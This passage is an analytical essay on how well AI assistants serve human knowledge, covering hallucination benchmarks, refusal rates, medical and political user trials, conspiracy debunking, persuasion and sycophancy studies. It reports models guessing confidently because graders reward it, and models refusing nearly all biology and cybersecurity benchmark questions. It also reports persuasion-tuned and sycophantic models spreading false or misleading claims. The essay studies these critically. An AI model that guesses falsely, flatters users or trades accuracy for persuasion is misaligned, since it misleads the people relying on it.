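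Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-6 Astra led a 2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 44. The company then removed questions that had become too easy and launched the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on it with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ in much the same way as B and A. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, more than any other model, so its score of 46 implies it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. Fable 5.1 therefore has more power, but Carbon is more reliable, since about 93% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer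 is less than about half the credit for a right one.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate," which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The rest are partial answers and refusals. GPT-5's rate in 2025 was 81%, although it got only about 49% of all the questions wrong and 39% right. A low rate can also go with very little power, since a model could reach 0% by declining every question. In the earlier 2026 ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined most questions.

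None of these percentages measures how many of an ordinary person's questions an assistant would answer correctly. The AA-Omniscience models had no search tools, and only an expert in the field would be expected to know the answers. With search, an assistant could probably answer many more of the questions. But the tests are also easy in one respect, because every question has a short, settled, published answer. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

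### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models give confident false answers largely because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

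Kalai and colleagues' argument has two steps. The first concerns the initial stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, and a birthday that appears only once in the text is hard to tell apart from a plausible wrong date. They conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid those errors, but it would imitate the text poorly.

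Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, and most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess can then only help, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that knows the same things but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide, such a reply might still score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

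They propose putting a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability q of being right can then expect to score q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) by answering. That is above zero only if q is greater than t, so answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more confident than the target. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9.

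The same formula explains the break-even point between A and B. A penalty of 31/9 corresponds to a target of 77.5%. If A does as well as B on the 60 questions that B answers, it gets 31 of the other 40 right, which is also 77.5%. So the choice between them depends on whether the user wants answers that have a 77.5% chance of being true.

Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the mainstream benchmarks, because a few specialized tests of hallucination can't outweigh all the others. They add that search tools don't remove the problem, since a model still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing.

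The argument is convincing about which way grading pushes models, but it doesn't measure how hard. Companies may also have commercial reasons to discourage refusals. In the Reuters Institute's survey, chatbots appealed to people partly because they seemed able to answer anything, and an assistant that often declines would lose that appeal. Either pressure could explain why the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits stopped declining questions.

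Neither pressure makes guessing inevitable. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader on AA-Omniscience in 2025, got 36% of questions right and about 31% wrong. Carbon got 59% right and 5% wrong, but on a revised set of questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, such a large drop in wrong answers suggests that developers have become much better at getting models to decline when they don't know.

### Where assistants run out of answers

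Models working from memory are most clearly weak on subjects that few people have written about. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation without using web search. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or year right. A search tool would probably have found the title, because universities list their dissertations, but it can't find a family recipe or a small firm's history that nobody has put online.

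Power on recent events is harder to assess because the factual benchmarks largely leave them out. Wei and colleagues excluded questions whose answers change over time and questions that could not be answered by the end of 2023. In the original AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions concerned information that first became public in 2025. A high score on either test is therefore almost no evidence that a model can answer questions about last week's news. The news audits are better evidence, and they found many outdated answers. For events after its training data ends, a model's power depends on whether it searches and what it finds.

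Local facts have both problems, since few people write about them and they change often. In States United's audit, ChatGPT couldn't look up a voter's polling place, so it left that question unanswered even when it linked to the right website. It also usually left out some of the candidates for governor. Assistants probably do worse on smaller races such as school board elections, which get far less coverage, though we can't establish that from an audit of governors' races.

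Publishers can also keep their articles from assistants by blocking the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages or by charging for access. There is little evidence on how many questions go unanswered as a result. Other outlets often report the same facts, and the Tow Center found AI search tools citing copies of articles on other sites, so a block may not keep the information from assistants. The loss is probably greatest for facts that only one outlet reports, such as what happened at a town's council meetings.

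In all these cases the assistant lacks the information. When an assistant refuses a question, it may have the answer, but the company has decided that it should not share it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation firm Vals AI. These were benchmark questions, so the refusal rate for a student's homework questions may be much lower.

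A user may still get an answer after a refusal, because Fable 5 can pass the question to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set measures power better if users actually get those answers, since a true answer counts the same whichever model gives it. Models from the same company also have different limits. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5 in those areas.

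### Questions that nobody had answered

Newspapers and encyclopedias mostly pass on what somebody already knows. Reporters get stories from witnesses and documents. An encyclopedia's editors summarize published work, so it has zero power on questions that nobody has answered. Readers can still use such sources to make discoveries. Thagard gives the example of Charles Darwin, who arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population growth.

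AI systems now answer some of these questions themselves. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, one of three discoveries announced in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it holds that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually much less concentrated than in the worst case. Three mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension and depends on a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and, a day later, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

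The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle, which Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) illustrates with a pencil on a desk. The aim is to turn the pencil so that it points in every direction while sweeping over as little of the desk as possible. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional version of the conjecture only in 2025. At the start of October 2026, no source contained the answer to whether either conjecture held in every dimension, but anyone could look it up by the end of the month.

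An earlier OpenAI release, on October 6, shows better than a single famous proof how often such attempts succeed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 230, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. This is impressive for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it is low as a measure of power, because most of the problems are still open.

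How far this ability extends beyond mathematics is less certain. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained the day after the release that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or its failure rate, which left no way to judge whether the method would work elsewhere. The figure of 372 out of 4,000 gives some indication of the failure rate. Marcus also suggested that the system might have succeeded because it worked in a field where a computer can check the answers, a concern that still matters for ordinary users.

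Most everyday questions have no such check. A system can try a proof many times and throw away the failures, but no program can confirm that a rash is harmless. Many questions also can't be answered by reasoning. Somebody has to look or call to find out whether a pharmacy is open tonight. The October 6 results came from an unreleased model, which used about three hours of computing per result, far more than a typical question gets.

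Some ordinary questions resemble mathematics. If someone asks why her spreadsheet shows the wrong total, the answer may not be written down anywhere, but an assistant can work it out and she can test it in a minute. The proofs give some reason to expect more power on questions like that, but very little reason to expect it on questions about local elections or a persistent cough.

Even in mathematics, a proof can answer one question and leave a related one open. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Once the proof of the local smoothing conjecture was public, a mathematician could learn that the conjecture is true, but to learn why, she still had to work through the proof or wait for someone to explain it.

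## Whether true answers become true beliefs

Goldman's criteria measure what people believe, while benchmarks measure what a system writes. People don't always believe what a system writes, whether it is true or false. If an assistant correctly tells a man that his chest pain needs urgent care and he doesn't believe it, the answer hasn't added to his knowledge. If it gives a student the wrong year for a battle and she notices the error, she still lacks the date but hasn't gained a false belief.

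Four steps have to succeed for a user to form a true belief from an assistant's answer. She has to ask about the right thing and mention the facts that matter. The assistant has to give a true answer to the question as she put it. She then has to take the right point from the answer, and trust it enough to believe it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, she ends up with a true belief about 66% of the time (0.9^4). An assistant that always gave true answers would raise that only to 73%, because the other three steps depend largely on her.

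A reader who trusts an assistant more is more likely to believe its false answers as well as its true ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A reader who believes every answer has 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. A reader who rejects a fifth of the answers at random has 72 true beliefs and 8 false ones, so the assistant is still 90% reliable for her but has less power. A third reader rejects half of the false answers and a tenth of the true ones. She has 81 true beliefs and 5 false ones, so the assistant is 94% reliable for her. Suspicion improves reliability only if the reader rejects a larger share of the false answers than of the true ones.

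### Medical advice

An Oxford trial compared how well language models did alone with how well members of the public did using the same models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios from a set of ten. They asked participants to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use, often a search engine.

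When given the full text of a scenario, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as they did, and named a relevant condition more often, in 47% of cases.

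The conversations suggest why the figure dropped from 95% to 34%. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but only about a third of users named one at the end. So about half of the drop came from what users told the model, and about half from what they took from its answers. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

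The participants were acting out a script. Someone who is really ill knows her symptoms better and has more reason to ask a second question. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the models were already close to perfect at naming conditions when tested alone, so a higher score on that test could hardly have helped the people using them.

### Political knowledge

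People seem to learn roughly as much about politics from a chatbot as from a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the trial, 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again.

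In the trial, researching statements with a chatbot or through search increased belief in the true ones and reduced belief in the false ones. This widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 on the trial's statistical scale. The two methods had nearly identical effects, with a difference of 0.02 and a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13.

Luettgau and colleagues treat this as evidence that the methods are practically equivalent, which seems too strong. They decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction would be negligible, but their range extends well beyond that. The data are compatible with a chatbot advantage half as large as the whole effect of doing research, or with a smaller advantage for search. A safer conclusion is that the trial found no difference and ruled out a very large one.

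Taylor and Richey report similar results in *AI chatbots and political learning*, which describes two nationally representative American survey experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantially from Google users in either learning or confidence.

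These trials include the baseline that most accuracy audits lack, and none shows a general advantage for assistants over ordinary search. But in the UK trial, the chatbots mostly could not search the web and the search engine had no AI summaries, and few people now face that choice. All the chatbot users also had a research task, so they probably read the answers more carefully than someone asking a passing question on a phone.

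### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Correcting an existing belief is harder. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and had them rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its counterevidence to their claims. Others talked with the AI about something unrelated.

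The debunking conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. The effect was still there two months later, and it also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A 20% reduction takes someone from 80 to 64, so a typical believer still thought the theory more likely true than false. By Goldman's measure, this is still a real gain.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a formal warning to readers. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published dataset contained extra rows caused by a code-merging error, and the analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them. The researchers reported that fixing these errors left the results substantially unchanged, but *Science* was still evaluating that claim when it issued the notice. Their corrected archive, *Data from: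 Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, dates from September 2026. It has 2,044 people in the main analyses and shows the same reduction in belief of about 20%.

Replications are stronger evidence than the researchers' own assurance. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The replications and the corrected data together make it likely that the effect is real.

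Other studies have extended it to new subjects. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A tailored AI conversation reduced their confidence in those claims more than either an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, in a study that ADL supported. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes new work in which chatbots countered theories that were still emerging. That is a harder test because reliable evidence is scarcer in the first days after an event.

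Facts seem to be the main reason these conversations change beliefs. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes another experiment, with nearly 1,000 people, in which it did not matter whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between tailoring arguments to a person's information and tailoring them to her values.

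The effect is probably smaller in everyday use. The experimenters chose the subject and instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory. Someone convinced that the moon landing was faked has little reason to start such a conversation, and might instead ask for evidence that it was faked.

The same technique can also spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models had their standard safeguards, but the instructions allowed them to lie. Models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage across several leading models.

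Some results did favor the truth. Large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Debunking also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the misleading conversations had little effect on them, so false beliefs may spread less easily than true ones. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

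An accuracy instruction helps only if whoever controls the model wants to include it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues show that without such an instruction, readers' own judgment gives them limited protection.

### When the aim is to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. It had 76,977 people in the UK each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The study compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It also used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims the models made. On a sample of claims, the system's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

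GPT-4o moved opinions about 3 points further in a conversation than with a 200-word written message, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Using personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average. The most effective strategy was to have the model present a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

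The models were fairly accurate, with 81% of claims rated more accurate than not. But the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply predicted to be most persuasive (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
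| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | No significant change | +4.9 points |

Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence also made its claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

In reward modeling, the technique in the second row of the table, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a separate model predicted how much each would shift the person's opinion. The system then sent the reply with the highest prediction. This procedure neither required nor penalized false statements.

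The large number of claims probably persuaded people, rather than the falsehoods among them, and a model that produces many claims quickly probably gets more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

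Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average in the study was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The persuasive system would therefore make about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, compared with 4.7 and 0.9. A listener who believed everything would gain about 11 more true beliefs and between 5 and 6 more false ones. She would be better off only if a false belief harmed her less than about 1.9 times as much as a true one helped her. Even this comparison is too favorable to the persuasive system, because a speaker arguing for one side can select true facts that give a misleading picture.

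The study measured people's opinions on policy, not which claims they believed. Someone who comes to favor a different tax has not necessarily gained or lost a true belief. The study therefore shows that models can change minds while supplying more false claims, but not how many false beliefs resulted.

Still, it suggests how an institution would behave if it were rewarded only for convincing people. Suppose a firm earned money each time its assistant changed someone's mind. It would want the assistant to make many claims, whether or not they were true, and checking them would cost money without making the assistant more convincing. If nobody penalized the firm for errors, it would tend to produce more of them. Koppl's crime laboratories had a similar incentive to please prosecutors.

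Political campaigns come close to this description. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with voters. It also found that AI could out-persuade expert humans, in a comparison that included four world champion debaters. Most companies that offer general assistants are not paid for each mind changed. But training models on users' ratings may reward answers that sound convincing, and users who don't know the truth can't reliably rate a convincing falsehood lower.

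Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. Training on earlier persuasive conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Such an improvement still depends on a firm wanting it or someone requiring it.

The study's effects may also be larger than those in ordinary life. Participants were paid, and the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many people would choose to have such conversations.

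### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. It matters because people often treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that a friend has misremembered an event, and she asks an assistant. She assumes it would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 20% of the time if she were wrong. Given those rates, Bayes's rule says that its agreement should raise her credence from 0.60 to 0.87. But if the assistant actually agrees with 95% of people who are right and 90% of people who are wrong, her credence should rise only to 0.61, so she has become much more confident on almost no evidence. Goldman and Shaked's theorem does not guarantee her a gain here, because she badly underestimates how often the assistant agrees with people who are wrong.

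In the second part of the UK AI Security Institute's political knowledge research, Luettgau and colleagues tested sycophancy with 1,711 people. Some used ordinary GPT-4o, while others used a version instructed to support whatever they already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen view. The researchers found no difference in how far participants' beliefs moved toward the truth. The estimated effect of the instructions was 0.03, with a range from −0.06 to 0.12.

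This is somewhat reassuring, but an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If a sycophantic assistant strengthens one person's belief in a false statement and another person's disbelief in it, the two changes cancel out. The effects of arguments for a randomly chosen side could cancel out too, which may be why this trial found no effect of persuasive instructions while Hackenburg and colleagues found large ones. The trial's measure of extremism counted only people whose political views crossed from one side of the scale to the other, so it would have missed anyone who only became more certain.

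Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, measured progress toward the truth more directly. They asked 557 people to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, with an AI system giving feedback. In the classic version of the puzzle, people see 2, 4, 6 and often guess that the rule is even numbers going up by two, when it may be any rising numbers. If an assistant then offers 8, 10, 12, the example is correct but fits both rules, so the user grows more confident without learning anything about which rule is right.

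In the number puzzle, people who received examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often as people using an ordinary model. The ordinary model, which had no special instructions, suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. Questions about vaccines or a marriage are very different from a number puzzle, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment shows how an assistant can keep someone in error without writing a false sentence, and checking each example for accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

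### Whether readers can tell good answers from bad

The trials in which people learned from chatbots don't show that people can spot bad answers. If a source is mostly right, a person who believes everything it says will become better informed. To test judgment, researchers need a source that is sometimes wrong or misleading, and the conspiracy experiments had one. People who talked to the misleading model rated it as more informative and collaborative than other participants rated the accurate one, and they reported greater trust in AI afterward. The participants started out unsure, so they were not simply rewarding a model for agreeing with a firm belief.

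Trust in an answer also depends on who is reading it. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims, and how credible they found its answers depended mainly on their own characteristics. Younger people found the answers more credible, as did people who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change or already knew ChatGPT. Correct answers may therefore be less convincing to people who doubt the consensus, even though they need those answers most.

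The philosopher P.D. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots are hard to judge because they frustrate each of five methods people use to judge claims they find online.

One way to judge whether a claim is true is to consider the source's authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any, because it models language and has no independent model of the world. Another way is to consider the style. A person who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn a field's language and its content together, but a chatbot can write that way whether or not the physics is right.

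A reader can also ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus thinks this works for rejecting absurd answers but not for accepting reasonable ones. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that two of those names must be wrong. But a plausible answer from a chatbot could be a guess, whereas a human writer would normally indicate that she was guessing.

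A reader who already knows part of a subject can test a source on that part and then trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though the word usually means something else in AI research. It works for human experts because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT, however, could give a good account of a well-known argument related to a thesis and then a terrible account of the thesis itself, so the good answer told the reader little about whether to trust the other.

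The last method is to sample several sources and believe only what more than one of them reports. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to do this. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. They did not exist, but ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. A reader could compare the chatbot with traditional sources, but Magnus asks why she should then use the chatbot at all.

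Part of this argument is out of date, because Magnus was writing about chatbots from 2023. His example depended on a subject covered in only a handful of papers. Assistants can now search for such papers and link to them, so readers can check their answers. His question about sampling also has a practical answer, because an assistant can find sources the reader would not have found alone.

The argument about authority seems weaker than the one about style. People reasonably trust a thermometer, which doesn't care about the truth, because others have tested it. An assistant could earn trust in the same way, whatever is going on inside it. Magnus replies that chatbots vary too much by company, topic and wording for such testing to justify trust, and that companies change them without notice. The audits of news and election answers largely support him on the variation, since error rates for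 the same assistants changed greatly with the question.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests deciding whether to rely on AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they have beliefs or intentions. On this view, choosing between two assistants is much like the problem Goldman studied of a layperson choosing between two experts. The comparison is useful, but it needs care in the places Magnus identifies, because a confident tone and a good answer to the last question are weaker evidence about an assistant than about a doctor.

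A reader would benefit most from knowing how often a particular assistant is right about a particular kind of question, which she can't learn from the answer itself. A voter who knew that an assistant gave wrong registration deadlines one time in eight would have good reason to check the official website, however well the answer was written.

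## How fast, how cheaply and for how many people (speed, efficiency and fecundity)

Checking an answer takes time, and people often use assistants to save time. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of those who use chatbots for news said chatbots are faster than other ways of getting it. A quick false answer does not count as speed in Goldman's sense. Speed depends both on how long a person needs to find the answer to a question and on how long a new fact, or the correction of an old mistake, takes to reach the people who rely on the source.

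### The time a person needs

In experiments, people usually finish tasks sooner with an assistant than with a search engine, but whether they get the right answer depends on the task.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues gave 90 Americans five pairs of SUVs and asked which car in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool's users took about half as long, and on the first four pairs they were right as often as the search users. The researchers chose the fifth pair because the model tended to get one car's cargo space wrong. On that pair, 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search users. Most of the tool's users (30) asked it only one question about that pair, and 23 of them got a wrong reply and made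 the wrong choice. The 11 who asked four or more questions all chose correctly.

A larger experiment favored the assistant more clearly. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, assigned 1,526 Americans to ChatGPT or Google, and the ChatGPT users were faster and more often right. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that in one task 59% of ChatGPT users correctly picked the best of three theme parks by a set of criteria, compared with 39% of Google users. The relevant facts were hard to find with a search engine, which probably explains the gap.

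Luettgau and colleagues found a much smaller time saving in their trial of political research, where chatbot and search users learned about the same amount. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023), an early experiment with 95 people, found that ChatGPT users spent less time and did about as well overall. But it also found that ChatGPT had weaknesses in fact-checking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*.

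People can also finish sooner without finding the right answer. In Khodakov's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, 28 people had up to ten minutes for each of two hard tasks. The first was to find a prizewinning student's thesis, and the second was to work out what was wrong with some apples in photographs. Those who used the model Grok 4.3 stopped two to three minutes earlier than those who used the search engine DuckDuckGo and were more satisfied, but hardly anyone in either group got an answer right.

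| Task | Time with assistant | Time with search | Success with assistant | Success with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four easy car comparisons (Spatharioti and colleagues) | 1.6 minutes each | 3.4 minutes each | 95% | 92% |
| One hard car comparison (Spatharioti and colleagues) | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 47% | 93% |
| Two political topics (Luettgau and colleagues) | 17.9 minutes | 19.8 minutes | Similar gain | Similar gain |
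| A student's thesis (Khodakov) | 7.4 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 1 of 14 people got anything right | 1 of 14 |
| Apple diseases (Khodakov) | 5.6 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The times for the car comparisons are averages over all five pairs. Dividing them by the share of right answers gives the time per right answer, which seems a natural measure of speed. On the easy pairs, it is 1.7 minutes with the tool and 3.7 with search. On the hard pair, it is 3.4 and 3.7 minutes, if the average times apply there too. By this measure, the tool was still slightly faster on the hard pair, even though more than half of its users got it wrong. The measure treats a wrong answer as lost time, but the person has also gained a false belief and stopped looking, so a figure for speed means little without one for reliability.

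Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or 2024. A more recent one used Gemini 3 Flash, but it compared the assistant with watching videos rather than with web search. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) asked 917 people questions about short YouTube videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. People with the assistant worked 10.5% faster when the videos lasted under a minute and 25% faster when they lasted up to five minutes. They were also more accurate, especially if they had skipped the part of the video that contained the answer.

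Some participants used an assistant that gave helpful answers for two rounds and then, on the researchers' instructions, plausible wrong answers in the third. Among those who skipped the relevant part of the video, accuracy in that round fell to about 20%. Their confidence hardly changed, averaging around 4.5 out of 5. This was a harsh test, because two rounds of good answers had given them a reason to trust the third. Still, it shows that people who save time by skipping the source have little chance of noticing when the answers are wrong.

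### The time a new fact or a correction needs

A model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date, the training cutoff. Suppose a model has a cutoff in January, comes out in July and stays in use until the following July. Its built-in knowledge is six months old on the first day and eighteen months old on the last. That doesn't matter for the date of a medieval battle, but if a shop has a 3% chance of changing its opening hours in any given month, it has a 31% chance of changing them at least once within a year (1 − 0.97^12).

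Live search can cut this delay to hours or minutes. Thagard noted that scientific information posted on the Web was available instantly, while publication in a journal could take months or years, and an assistant that searches can share this advantage. But the assistant has to run a search, which it may not do if the model can already produce an answer, and the search has to find the new page. The assistant then has to rely on that page over older ones and over what the model learned in training. A month after Pope Francis died, assistants told the EBU's journalists that he was still alive. At least one of these steps had presumably failed, since his death had been widely reported online.

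A correction can take longer to reach people than news does, because someone first has to notice the mistake. What happens after someone notices it differs between print, Wikipedia and AI models.

A printed mistake stays in every copy already sold. A newspaper can run a correction the next day and a book publisher can send out errata, but a reader who misses the notice keeps the false belief. The advantage of print is that its mistakes are public, because every copy of an edition has the same text and anyone who finds an error in one knows what the other readers saw.

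On Wikipedia, a reader who notices an error can usually fix it in a minute. The next visitor sees the new text, and the article's public history shows what changed and when. Corrections are delayed when no one notices the error. In 2005 a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations stayed in his biography for about four months. Wikipedia did not notify people who had read the false version when it was removed.

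Nobody can correct an error in a model by editing a page, because the answer comes from billions of numerical settings that also produce all the model's other answers. The error may also appear with one wording of a question but not with another. A user who points out the mistake may get an apology and a better answer, but this does not change what other users get when they ask the same thing. The company can retrain the model, which takes much longer than editing an article. It can also add an instruction or a filter, which is quicker but covers only the errors that someone has found and described. If an assistant searches the web, it may start giving the right answer after a website it reads corrects its page, without any action by the company.

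Once a company fixes an error, every later user of its assistant can benefit at once. Earlier users are harder to reach, because the false answer appeared in separate private conversations, perhaps worded differently each time, and outsiders cannot tell how many people read it. A company that keeps its users' conversations could in principle find those people and tell them, which a newspaper can't do for someone who bought a copy at a newsstand. Companies don't seem to do this routinely for factual errors, though it would correct beliefs better than print or Wikipedia can. It would not help people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because their copy keeps its errors.

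Assistants therefore probably correct errors about obscure people and places more slowly than errors about events that many websites report. The web has little information about obscure subjects to offset what the model learned in training, and few users know enough about them to complain.

### What an answer costs

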